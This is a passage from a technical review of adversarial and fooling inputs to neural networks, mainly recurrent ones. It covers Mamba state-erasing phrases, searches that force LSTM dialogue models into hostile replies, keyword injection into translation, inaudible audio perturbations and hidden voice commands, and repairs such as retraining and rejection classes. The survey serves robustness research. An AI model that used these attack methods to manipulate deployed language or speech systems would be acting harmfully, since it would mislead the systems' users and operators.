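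Training length also affected what Mamba remembered. When a character occupied only the top-left quarter of the picture and the model saw that quarter first, a model trained on up to 1,024 patches gradually lost the character while processing the three empty quarters, whereas one trained on up to 4,096 patches kept it almost unchanged.

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) reports a similar problem in language models. Perplexity is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual next token, and for several recurrent models, including Mamba, Mamba-2 and RWKV-6, it could rise sharply beyond their training length. In a small Mamba-2 model trained on 2,048 tokens, the spread of values in the state almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192.

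They propose that these models fail because long texts produce states the models never reached in training. To test this, they briefly continued training Mamba-2 from different starting states instead of the usual zeros. Starting from random noise helped the smallest of three models slightly and did not help the other two. Starting from the final states of other texts let all three handle 32,000 tokens after only 100 training steps, about 0.02% of the original training. The benefit therefore came from training on realistic states, not just varied ones. They did not analyze xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM, but expect it to behave similarly.

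Perplexity can rise without the model becoming more confident. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a 50,000-token vocabulary has a perplexity of 50,000, so any value below that could come from uncertainty alone. Only a higher value would prove that the model gave too much probability to wrong tokens.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also found that models that fail on long texts depend too much on the opening tokens. In their largest Mamba-2 model, removing the beginning of an 8,192-token text substantially changed the next prediction. The proof by Wang and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it concerns small changes to a token within one layer. The opening of a very long sequence may therefore matter to a fooling search as well as its end.

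### When a phrase erases earlier text

Mamba stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state, and it can't look back at those tokens once that information is overwritten. Le Mercier and colleagues studied short phrases that cause this forgetting through the same exponential decay, only much faster. If each token leaves at most half of the old state, at most 1.6% remains after six tokens.

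A search for six-token strings confirmed that a short string can overwrite the state in Mamba's first layer. With the best string, the state after a real text followed by the string had a cosine similarity of 0.997 to the state after the string alone, so the string had almost completely replaced the text in that layer.

The RoBench-25 benchmark measures the effect on answers. It uses 120 abstracts of machine-learning papers, each with two true-or-false questions. A prompt contains one target abstract, a short phrase, six unrelated abstracts and then the questions about the target abstract. A score of 0 means guessing or worse, and 1 means that every answer is correct. The table gives results for seven phrases written in ordinary language, using prompts that include a reminder before the questions to focus on the target abstract.

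| Model | Type | Score without a phrase | Average with a phrase | Lowest with a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | Recurrent | 0.275 | 0.165 | 0.083 |
| Mamba-2 | Recurrent | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 0.058 | 0.086 | 0.000 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | 0.892 | 0.926 | 0.683 |

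Without the reminder, Mamba's average score fell further, from 0.242 to 0.091. Five of the seven phrases reduced its accuracy by a statistically significant 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. A phrase with the same form but a harmless meaning still reduced it by 5.4 points, so the instruction to forget doesn't fully explain the drop.

The comparison with transformers is less conclusive. Pythia is the closest match to Mamba in size and training data, but its initial score was too low to fall much further. SmolLM3 started with a high enough score to show a large drop and was almost unaffected, but unlike Mamba it had been trained to follow instructions. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no Mamba model of SmolLM3's size that is equally capable. The seven phrases had no clear overall effect on Mamba-2, although a targeted search found others that reduced its score to 0.

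Jamba and Nemotron combine Mamba layers with attention, which gives them direct access to earlier tokens. That may explain why the seven phrases didn't affect Jamba, even though seven-eighths of its layers are Mamba. An evolved nonsense string containing an end-of-text marker did reduce Jamba's score to 0, but it did the same to Pythia, which isn't recurrent, so overwriting a recurrent state can't fully explain the string's effect.

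Erasing the first layer's state wasn't enough to cause much forgetting. Most strings that a genetic search evolved to erase that state did less damage than the ordinary phrases. The damage was more closely related to the size of the outputs in Mamba's middle layers. When the search maximised the output size in one of these layers, it found a nonsensical string that lowered Mamba's score to 0.117, below the scores for six of the seven phrases.

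Lost memory is a different failure from confident misclassification. The phrase removes evidence for the correct answers without adding evidence for the wrong ones. A model that had lost the abstract from memory could respond sensibly by giving "true" and "false" equal probability. Its accuracy would be 50%, but it wouldn't have been fooled. Le Mercier and colleagues scored only the answers, not the probabilities, so their results can't distinguish this uncertainty from false confidence.

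The two failures could still occur together. If a string overwrites the network's whole state, a classifier that uses only the final state should treat a text ending in that string much like the string alone. If the string also fools the classifier by itself, appending it to almost any text would then produce the same confident label.

### Nonsense input to current recurrent models

Nobody appears to have published a search for nonsense inputs that classifiers built on Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM label with high confidence. The closest tests measure how language models continue a meaningless prompt.

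Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, gave random characters and nonsense syllables to a Mamba-2 model and three transformers. The measure was

1 − H / ln V,

where H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities and V is the size of the vocabulary. It is 0 when all tokens are equally likely and 1 when one token gets all the probability.

| Prompt | Mamba-2 | Average of three transformers |
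|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text and code | 0.670 | 0.338 |
| Random characters | 0.540 | 0.268 |
| Nonsense syllables | 0.535 | 0.286 |
| Empty | 0.704 | 0.314 |

Hryszko concludes that Mamba-2 concentrates its probability about twice as much as transformers do, but the transformer figures look unreliable. Their standard deviation within a single generated text averaged 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.46 for values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.30. Nearly all the values must therefore have been close to 0 or 1, with roughly 70% near 0, where a model chooses almost evenly from its entire vocabulary. Such a model would write mostly random tokens, so a fault in recording the scores seems more likely.

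The Mamba-2 results are more plausible and suggest that nonsense prompts made the model less certain. With its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a value of 0.670 corresponds to an even choice among about 36 tokens, and 0.540 to one among about 145. These values are averages over roughly 500 tokens that the model wrote after each prompt, so they mostly reflect how certain it was when continuing its own text.

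In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often meaningless prompts of about 40 tokens cause a model to write at least 20,000 tokens. They tested ten open models, including two from the Nemotron family. On a common set of prompts, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had the lowest rate, 0.13%, compared with 0.9% for the older Nemotron Nano 9B v2. Phi-4-reasoning, a transformer, reached 20,000 tokens every time.

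The source of the nonsense prompts mattered as much as the model. Nemotron Nano's rate rose from 0.9% to 54.5% when Eshra and colleagues built the prompts from its own token embeddings instead of those of a small Qwen model. A model can run on for 20,000 tokens whether or not it is confident in what it writes.

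## Speech, translation and dialogue: when the output is also a sequence

A classifier assigns a probability to each of a few classes, but a model for translation, dialogue or speech transcription outputs a whole sentence. So many sentences are possible that even a correct one rarely gets a probability near 99%. A test for fooling inputs therefore needs another measure of confidence.

### Measuring confidence in a sentence

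Many translation and dialogue models of the late 2010s consisted of two LSTMs. The first, the encoder, reads the input x. The second, the decoder, writes the output one token at a time, using the encoder's hidden states and the tokens it has already written. The probability of an output y_1, …, y_m is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) · P(y_2 | y_1, x) · … · P(y_m | y_1, …, y_(m−1), x).

The simplest test checks whether the model outputs the target sentence under greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. It doesn't measure how probable those tokens are. In a 30,000-word vocabulary, a word with a probability of 3% can still be the most likely one.

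Another measure is the average log-probability per token, which allows comparisons between sentences of different lengths. But an average can hide one very unlikely word. Take a reply of four words and an end marker:

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Word 2 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Word 3 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Word 4 | 0.0001 | −9.21 |
| End marker | 0.5 | −0.69 |
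| Average | | −2.40 |

One of the dialogue models that He and Glass tested gave real replies an average log-probability of −3.95 per token, so this reply looks more likely than a typical real one. But the fourth word has a probability of only 1 in 10,000 at that point in the reply. If that word is what makes the reply an insult, the average is misleading. A stricter test uses the least likely token, and this reply fails it because that token scores −9.21.

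Even the strict measure requires far less than 99% confidence. A log-probability of −3.95 is a probability of 1.9%, and a reply with five such tokens has a probability of about three in a billion. Meeting the threshold only means that the model gives each target token at least the probability it gives the average token of a real reply.

### Driving a dialogue model to a chosen reply

He and Glass used all three measures to test whether any input could make an LSTM dialogue model produce a hostile reply. They trained models on Ubuntu technical-support chats, Switchboard telephone conversations and OpenSubtitles film dialogue. Each model's input was only the previous sentence, cut to 15 words. One version passed the encoder's last hidden state to the decoder, and the other used attention over all the encoder's states.

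The target replies were 1,000 hostile ones written by hand, such as insults, threats and refusals to help; 500 ordinary ones that each model had produced itself; and 500 random strings of common words.

They began with relaxed searches on the Ubuntu model with attention. One search adjusted the input embeddings freely. The other gave every dictionary word a number between 0 and 1 at each position and added the penalty

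(sum of the numbers) − 2 × (largest number),

which is lowest when one word has a 1 and all the others have a 0. The table gives the share of target replies that the model then wrote by greedy decoding.

| Search | Ordinary replies | Hostile replies |
|---|---|---|
| Free embeddings | 95% | 7.2% |
| Relaxed tokens | 63.4% | 1.7% |
| Relaxed tokens after projection to real words | 0% | 0% |

For the ordinary replies, the penalty had brought the relaxed inputs very close to single words, but projection still changed every reply, usually to something generic.

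Their token-swap search, which tries real words from a gradient-based shortlist, did much better. It found inputs for 82.8% of the same ordinary replies, and for 65% on the model without attention. The relaxed search had therefore missed suitable real-word inputs that existed.

The ordinary replies can also be used to measure how often the token-swap search fails. The model wrote each reply in response to a real test sentence, so every reply has at least one input that produces it. The search failed to find one for 17% of the replies when the model had attention and 35% when it did not. Few searches for fooling inputs can be checked this way. On Switchboard and OpenSubtitles, greedy decoding produced too few different replies to fill a list, so He and Glass sampled ordinary replies and applied the least-likely-token measure. The search succeeded for at least 99.4% of those replies.

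The next table gives the results for hostile replies on the models with attention. The threshold is each model's average log-probability per token on real replies. In the "natural" columns, the input must also be at least as likely per word as real text under a separate LSTM language model.

| Training data | Greedy decoding | Every token above threshold | Same, natural input | Average above threshold | Same, natural input |
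|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| Switchboard | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| OpenSubtitles | 6.6% | 29.4% | 9.8% | 73.5% | 60.8% |

The models without attention had similar or slightly lower rates. The two thresholds gave very different rates because, as in the numerical example, the models usually gave the hostile word itself a low probability, while the common words around it raised the average. The rates also depend heavily on the cut-offs. When He and Glass halved the required probability per token, the average-based rate for Ubuntu rose from 57.7% to 79.2%.

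The 6.6% for OpenSubtitles is the closest result to a fooling input in the usual sense. The inputs were strings such as "we do i it fine , i you want i what", to which the model's greedy reply was a statement of dislike. A hostile reply is wrong for nearly any input, so it can be called an error without deciding how the model should answer nonsense. But the model had learned to produce hostile replies because film dialogue contains many of them. On the two politer collections, the search found no input that made a hostile reply the greedy choice. A few such inputs could still exist, since the search also failed to find inputs for many ordinary replies.

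Requiring natural input changes the test, because the input now resembles something a user might type. In one Ubuntu example, a question about how to change a password made "what is your password" a likely reply. The requirement lowered the success rate only slightly under the average measure, but it removed two-thirds of the successes under the stricter measure on OpenSubtitles. With natural input, more than 70% of the hostile Ubuntu replies that passed the strictest version of the test never appeared in the training data. He and Glass explain that technical chats use violent verbs for stopping a computer program, and the model combined these with "you". The model is trained to produce likely replies, but its training includes no examples of replies to avoid.

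The Switchboard model made little use of its input, so changing that input could do little to steer the reply. This may explain the low rates on Switchboard more than robustness does. With attention, the dialogue model had a perplexity of 40.65, barely better than the 42.0 of a language model that ignored the previous sentence. On Ubuntu the gap was much wider, at 50.95 against 61.68.

None of the random word strings passed any test on any model, even with the lower threshold. He and Glass attribute this to the decoder, which works much like a language model and gives ungrammatical text a low probability whatever the encoder provides. They did not repeat the experiment with free embeddings, so it's unclear whether unrestricted inputs could have made the strings pass.

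To rule out search failure, He and Glass also built a model small enough to test on every possible input. It read up to six characters from an alphabet of 33 and wrote the next word letter by letter. They report running all 33^6 inputs, about 1.29 billion, and none produced any of 500 hostile strings or 18,000 random ones. Nonsense inputs often led to near-words such as "consultanc" and "standed". They put the share of outputs outside the dictionary at 19.81% for the model without attention, but the 2.5 million such outputs they counted would be only 0.2% of all inputs.

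### Translation and summaries

Cheng and colleagues attacked LSTM models that summarise news and translate English into German. They measured success by logits. To place a keyword k in the output, their search reduces

min over positions t of max(−ε, (highest logit of any other word at t) − (logit of k at t)).

The value is negative once k leads at some position, and ε sets the target size of that lead. For several keywords, the search sums one such term per keyword and blocks positions that another keyword already occupies.

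The attack on translation put one keyword into the translations of all 500 test sentences, two into 91.0% of them and three into 69.6%. The three-keyword attack replaced an average of 5.3 words in sentences that averaged 11.5, so little more than half of the original remained. The altered sentences are still adversarial examples, because the search starts from a real sentence and is designed to keep most of it. The replacement words were often related in meaning to the keywords. To get "police arrest" into the summary of a text about Boris Yeltsin's illness, the attack inserted "cops cops" into the text.

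A second attack tried to change the output completely. It succeeded for 84% to 86% of summaries, with two or three input words replaced, and for 89.4% of translations. But success only required a different word at every position, so a summary that kept its words and shifted them by one place could count. In one successful example, the summaries before and after the attack both described flooding on a river.

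Cheng and colleagues conclude that such models are more robust than convolutional image classifiers because their inputs are discrete and their possible outputs almost unlimited. The comparison can't separate these causes from recurrence, since the network, input and output all differ. They also report that the one-keyword attack succeeded 17% less often on a transformer, which has the same kinds of input and output. This suggests that recurrence didn't make their LSTM models harder to attack, though it is a single result, reported briefly.

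In July 2018, *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that Google Translate users were getting strange English prophecies from meaningless input. In an example from The Forward's *Google Translate Keeps Spitting Out Creepy Religious Prophecies*, the word "dog" typed 19 times and translated from Maori became a warning about the Doomsday Clock, the end times and the return of Jesus. According to Language Log's *Electric sheep*, Google had described the system in 2016 as an LSTM with eight encoder and eight decoder layers.

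Dazed's *Google Translate is fucking up and sending out doomsday messages* notes that religious books were a common source of training text for languages with few other translations. If the encoder provides nothing useful, the decoder can still produce text in the style of its training data. That would explain the prophecies, but the model may have had very low confidence in each word, and nobody outside Google could see the probabilities to check.

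### Audio that only a machine understands

Speech lets researchers test attacks on a recurrent network with continuous input. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an LSTM that converts speech to text. DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second and, for each frame, gives a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol.

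A letter usually lasts for several frames, so many frame-by-frame sequences stand for the same phrase. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) handles this by merging repeated symbols and then deleting blanks. A phrase's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to it. Suppose the letter "a" has a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4 in each of two frames. Then "a, a", "a, blank" and "blank, a" all reduce to "a", which has a probability of 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. The empty phrase has a probability of 0.16.

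Carlini and Wagner searched for a small change δ to a recording x that makes the network transcribe a chosen phrase t. They minimised

‖δ‖² − c · ln P(t | x + δ)

by gradient descent, subject to a limit on the loudness of δ. The constant c balances the two goals. Whenever the search succeeded, they lowered the limit and continued, for up to 5,000 steps.

They tried to make the network transcribe each of 100 recordings as ten different wrong phrases, and succeeded every time. The loudest point of the change was on average 31 decibels below that of the original, or about 3% of its amplitude. They could also make the network write 50 characters per second, the most its frames allow, with a change that peaked at about 13% of the original's peak amplitude.

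These were adversarial examples, because a listener still hears the original sentence. The same method produced chosen transcripts from five-second clips of classical music, with 20,000 steps and a change of about 10% of the music's amplitude. The clips contained no speech, so the correct transcript was empty. This is a recurrent counterpart to the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, because the search reached a chosen output from an unrelated input. People would still recognise the clips as music, though. Carlini and Wagner don't give the number of clips.

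Carlini and Wagner also don't report how confident DeepSpeech was. In an example they plotted, the transcript matched the target once −ln P(t | x + δ) fell below 10, or a probability of only about 0.005%. A search that keeps making δ quieter also tends to end near the point where the transcript changes. Random noise too faint to affect normal recordings undid these attacks. They could make an example that survived such noise by aiming for higher confidence, but this made δ about 10 decibels louder.

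The experiments also bear on the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that LSTMs are close to linear. If DeepSpeech were nearly linear around a recording, one large step along the gradient should reach the chosen phrase. Such a step could garble the transcript but not produce the chosen phrase. The target's probability rose at first and then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the many LSTM steps and the conversion of sound into frequencies. Repeated small steps did produce the phrase, so fooling this network doesn't depend on its being nearly linear.

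Two years earlier, in *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) had made commands that people could hear but not understand. Their first method reduces a spoken command to the acoustic features that speech recognisers typically use, then rebuilds a sound from those features and adds noise. This removes much of what helps a human listener. The researchers adjusted the settings by hand until they found the command unintelligible but Google's recogniser on two phones still accepted it.

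| Command | Normal, phones | Normal, people | Obfuscated, phones | Obfuscated, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 89% | 95% | 23% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 69% | 45% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 87% | 40% | 95% |

The last row shows why an attack's designers shouldn't judge whether its results are meaningless. They knew the command and thought they had made it unintelligible, but nearly everyone else understood it.

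Google's recogniser was probably recurrent at the time. Carlini and colleagues refer to an update announced in *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015), which, as quoted by Android Authority, called the new models "a special extension of recurrent neural networks". The "OK Google" result is therefore good evidence that a recurrent system in public use responded to sound that most people couldn't interpret. But like input reduction, the method starts from a real example and keeps what the machine uses, so it doesn't show that noise could be turned into any command.

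The second method did build commands from scratch, using full knowledge of the parameters of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. It compressed each speech sound into about four frames, where natural speech might use a dozen. One command worked 82 of the 100 times it was played through a loudspeaker. People understood the commands in one of 377 attempts, and when the researchers placed one between two spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to write it down. Sphinx uses older statistical models and no neural network, so this kind of failure doesn't require recurrence or convolution.

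### Discrete input or recurrence?

The speech results make recurrence an unlikely explanation for the failed searches on text. Gradient descent reached every target on DeepSpeech, even though the signal passed through an LSTM at each of hundreds of frames. Unlike a classifier that reads out only its last state, though, DeepSpeech produces an output at every frame, which gives the gradient a short route from each letter to the sound around it.

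A convolutional network gave a similar result on audio. In *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise 35 spoken words, then used gradient ascent to change random noise into each word. The network accepted 96.8% of the results, but a second network with the same design and training accepted only 7.6%. Listeners rated the clarity of the speech from 1 (completely unclear) to 5, and only one of the 35 words averaged above 1.5. Gradient searches therefore succeed on both recurrent and convolutional networks when the input is continuous.

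Comparing DeepSpeech with a dialogue model is less informative, because they differ in more than the type of input. A five-second recording at 16,000 samples per second gives the search 80,000 numbers to adjust, while a 15-word message to a dialogue model gives it only 15 words. A speech recogniser's output also has to follow its input closely, while a dialogue model can often do well with a generic reply.

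The Ubuntu experiment provides better evidence because it compared search methods on the same network and targets. Free embeddings produced 95% of the ordinary replies, relaxed tokens produced none after projection, and the token-swap search produced 82.8% with real words. Discreteness therefore made one search method fail, but most of the replies could still be produced with real words. Even free embeddings produced only 7.2% of the hostile replies, so discreteness can't be the main obstacle for those. Either the decoder rarely allows such replies as its first choice, or gradient descent failed to find the inputs that would produce them.

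### Current speech recognisers

Speech recognition has largely moved away from recurrent networks. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) tested seven recognisers as representatives of mainstream technology, and all of them use transformers, convolutional layers or both. The recent findings therefore show that recognisers without recurrence still produce fluent output from nonsense, but they can't show how a recurrent recogniser would behave.

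In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's transformer-based speech recogniser, 301,317 clips without speech, including animal sounds, machinery, artificial noise and silence. The model produced words for 40.3% of them. The researchers did not search for inputs that would fool it, so this rate is the kind of baseline a fooling test needs.

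Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of the invented transcripts. Others credited people or groups with writing subtitles, which suggests they came from the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. The same recording often led to different text when the researchers cut it to another length, so the content of the sound mattered less than might be expected. In a test with 200 recordings, Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips. Input length can therefore affect the response to nonsense even in a network without a recurrent state.

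Barański and colleagues had Whisper choose the most likely token at each step and did not report the tokens' probabilities. The 40.3% is therefore a rate of wrong output, some of which may have had low confidence. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) still treats fluent text from non-speech audio as a failure that needs fixing.

How a speech recogniser generates its output seems to affect the kind of mistake it makes. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) added nearly inaudible changes to speech in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They computed the changes on public models and tested them on privately adapted versions of the same models. The average word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct text, rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

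Whisper sometimes replaced the whole sentence with fluent text. For example, it turned a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late into a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. wav2vec2 and MMS, which both use CTC, instead made local errors, such as broken or misspelled words. Whisper's decoder uses the previous tokens to predict each new one, as the LSTM decoder in Google Translate did, while a CTC model has no such feedback. The fluent but invented text therefore appears to come from this feedback, which both recurrent networks and transformers can have.

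Attacks also tend to transfer poorly between the two designs. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports that changes made to fool CTC models had much less effect on Whisper. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) found that most attacks also transferred poorly in the opposite direction, but one that altered learned speech features and then rebuilt the sound did transfer. As with evolved sentences, poor transfer is weak evidence that a model is robust.

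Some newer systems are better at recognizing when audio contains no speech. *MECAT* (2025) gave two clips without speech to models that describe audio in words. Both tested versions of Qwen2.5-Omni reported a spoken sentence or word in each clip, while the later Qwen3-Omni-Flash and Google's Gemini 2.5 models correctly reported no speech. Two clips are too few to estimate an error rate, and nobody had searched for sounds that would mislead the better models.

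## Retraining the network or rejecting nonsense inputs

Researchers have tried two fixes for networks that give confident answers to nonsense inputs: adding fooling inputs to the training data so that the network learns to respond differently, and rejecting suspicious inputs before anyone relies on the answer.

Retraining looks more effective than it is if researchers test the retrained network only on old fooling inputs, because the network may have memorised them or learned to recognise the style of the program that made them. A sound test is to repeat the search on the retrained network, with at least the original budget, and see whether it finds new fooling inputs.

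### Retraining image classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues ran such a test in 2014. They added a class of fooling images evolved in the indirect encoding to the training set. They then trained a new network on this set and evolved images against that network. For MNIST, they added 6,000 images in the first round and 1,000 in each later round. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the researchers could still evolve unrecognisable images that the newest network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

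On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. That round used 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of images in an ordinary class, and retraining without this imbalance didn't prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that retraining worked better on ImageNet than on handwritten digits because images from the indirect encoding are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

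They also tested the retrained network on 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, which uses the same encoding, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had therefore learned to detect the look of the encoding, whether or not a picture showed anything recognisable. Since the new search also used that encoding, the drop to 11.7% is weak evidence that retraining helps against other searches. In *SPOOF*, the single-pixel search still fooled classifiers retrained this way.

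Combining networks gave only partial protection. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three networks with different designs and evolved images to raise that average. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with an average confidence of 90% or above, and the median confidence was 65.2%.

### An entropy penalty for LSTMs

Feng and colleagues tried to make their models uncertain about the short texts left by input reduction. They reduced every training example and then trained the existing models further to maximise

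Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)).

The first sum covers the real examples x with their correct answers y, and rewards the model for giving those answers a high probability. The second covers the reduced examples x̃ and rewards entropy,

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k,

which is highest when the probability is spread evenly. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. In training, the researchers alternated two batches of real examples with two batches of reduced ones.

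They then ran input reduction again on the repaired models and showed people the results. In the table, people's accuracy on SNLI is the average over its three labels.

| | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on real inputs, before | 77.41 | 85.71 | 61.61 |
| After | 78.03 | 85.72 | 61.54 |
| Average words left by reduction, before | 2.27 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| After | 4.97 | 2.20 | 2.87 |
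| People's accuracy on reduced text, before | 31.7 | 47.0 | 40.6 |
| After | 51.6 | 48.9 | 51.9 |

The models stayed about as accurate on real inputs. Reduction had cut the question about Tesla to "did", but now cut it only to "spend Astor money on?", and the model's confidence in the reduced version was 0.52 instead of 0.91. The gain on SNLI was much smaller. Reduced inputs there averaged 2.20 words, still very little for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and people's accuracy on entailment rose only from 27.66% to 32.37%, about what guessing would give.

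Training on randomly shortened texts of the same lengths brought no such improvement. Evidently, the models had to be trained on the particular fragments for which they had made confident predictions.

All three models contain LSTMs, and Feng and colleagues tested the retrained models with a new search, so this is the best evidence that retraining can help recurrent networks. But the number of words left is an indirect measure. Reduction stops when the label changes, so a longer remainder means the label changes sooner, and the model could still be confident up to that point. In one SNLI example, the reduced input grew from "dancing" to "two man dancing" after retraining, but the model's confidence in "contradiction" was 0.717, compared with 0.706 before. The new search also used the same kind of edit as the old one, so retraining might not help against word strings built from scratch.

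### Old sentences and new searches

Di Giovanni and Brambilla's experiment shows how much the choice of test matters. They ran EFSG, their evolutionary search for fooling sentences, five times on BERT base. They then trained five new models, each on the original training data plus the fooling sentences from one run. The new models were as accurate on real sentences as the old ones. Each new model then classified the fooling sentences from the four runs it had not trained on.

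| Share misclassified | Grammaticality | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base, ordinary training | 99% | 97% |
| BERT base, retrained on fooling sentences | 46% | 45% |

By this test, retraining more than halved the error rate. But Di Giovanni and Brambilla then ran EFSG on the retrained grammaticality models and found that average scores rose much as they had on ordinary BERT. They concluded that the retrained models were as difficult to fool as ordinary BERT. One of the new strings, "all students the mailer believed holiday wanted left lost", scored 0.980. RoBERTa had also rejected about half of the old sentences but was easy to fool when the search was run on RoBERTa itself.

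The new search found no fooling sentences for the retrained paraphrase models, but it may have been too weak for this task, as it may have been with BERT large and RoBERTa. The retrained models may also have learned a shortcut. Every fooling pair in their training data contained the same real sentence, so they could output "no" whenever that sentence appeared. The new search also used that sentence. When Di Giovanni and Brambilla tested the models on old fooling pairs with other real sentences, retraining helped less.

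Li and colleagues retrained a BERT film-review classifier on preposition strings made by their substitution method, AGPS, and then attacked it again.

| Strings added to the training data | Content words replaced | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.03% | 98.78% |
| 500 | 75.11% | 97.84% |
| 1,000 | 76.72% | 93.29% |
| 2,000 | 77.46% | 93.39% |

After retraining, the attack could replace fewer words, but the network's confidence stayed above 93%. The attack left about one content word in four unchanged, up from one in 25. In a film review, a single remaining word such as "joyful" can justify the label, so some of the new strings may no longer have been nonsense. Retraining on more strings didn't reduce the share of replaced words further.

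BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, so neither experiment shows how a recurrent network would respond. Li and colleagues also attacked LSTMs but reported the retraining test only for BERT.

### A separate class for nonsense

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, compared three repairs on RoBERTa. They turned real text into nonsense with nine methods, such as sorting the words alphabetically, deleting the less important half, or replacing that half with random tokens. Crowd workers judged 80% to 100% of the results incomprehensible, depending on the method.

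The first repair rejects any input on which the existing model's confidence is below a threshold. The second trains the model with an entropy penalty like that of Feng and colleagues, then applies a confidence threshold. The third adds an "invalid" class and trains the model to assign nonsense inputs to it.

| Nonsense recognised | Threshold only | Entropy penalty and threshold | "Invalid" class |
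|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 35.79% | 95.41% | 96.35% |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 57.95% | 89.22% | 97.10% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 29.20% | 88.72% | 95.24% |

Adding the extra class lowered accuracy on real text by less than two percentage points. But the training data contained all nine kinds of nonsense, and recognition often failed when Gupta and colleagues trained on one kind and tested on another. A model trained to reject alphabetically sorted text also rejected 99.43% of shuffled text, but only 41.45% of text with random replacements and 29.33% of text with deletions. Like the retrained ImageNet network, it had learned to detect a particular kind of nonsense. Gupta and colleagues did not look for new inputs that the repaired models would accept, so even 97% recognition doesn't mean that such inputs are hard to find.

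They also tested two LSTM-based models but did not repair them. On MNLI, these models kept their predictions on 73.5% and 75.8% of the nonsense inputs, compared with 71.7% for RoBERTa and 33.3% by chance. The LSTMs therefore needed repair as much as RoBERTa did, but adding an extra class for nonsense may work less well for them. After training with such a class, the plain LSTM of Taware and colleagues recognised only about a third of shuffled film reviews as nonsense.

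Gupta and colleagues tried three standard methods for improving calibration on real text, but the models still kept their labels on nonsense about as often as before. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of its predictions at 80% confidence are correct. The methods reduced RoBERTa's calibration error on MNLI from 0.11 to between 0.05 and 0.09. One of them, temperature scaling, divides all logits by the same number, which can't change any label. With two classes, it also can't change how inputs rank by confidence, so a threshold adjusted by the same scaling rejects exactly the same inputs as before.

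### Rejecting inputs with low confidence

A confidence threshold can work well when nobody has searched for inputs that pass it. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this on a bidirectional LSTM that recognises speech sounds. They ignored the blank symbol, which the network predicts with high confidence for most of a recording. The network was more confident about clean speech than about speech over background noise, such as traffic or a restaurant, in 98% to 100% of pairs. It was more confident about English than about Chinese in 85% of pairs.

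A fooling search raises the very score on which such a threshold depends, so a successful fooling input passes by definition. Training can still lower a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs in general, which might leave fewer of them for a search to find. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested this kind of training on gated recurrent units. They trained the networks to classify text, then trained them further to spread their probability evenly on sentences from Wikipedia. Instead of rewarding entropy, they minimised

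−(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k,

where K is the number of classes. This penalty is also lowest for an even spread, but it acts more strongly on extreme confidence. Suppose there are two classes, the leading one has probability p, and its logit is d higher than the other's. A small increase in d lowers the entropy at the rate d · p(1 − p), which is about 0.046 at 99% confidence but only 0.0009 at 99.99%. The most confident mistakes therefore get the weakest correction from an entropy penalty. The corresponding rate for the penalty of Hendrycks and colleagues is p − 1/2, or nearly 0.5 in both cases.

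To measure the effect, they set the confidence threshold so that it rejected 90% of texts from outside sources, such as emails, restaurant reviews and picture descriptions. They then counted how many of the network's normal inputs the same threshold rejected.

| Task | False alarms, ordinary training | False alarms after training on Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
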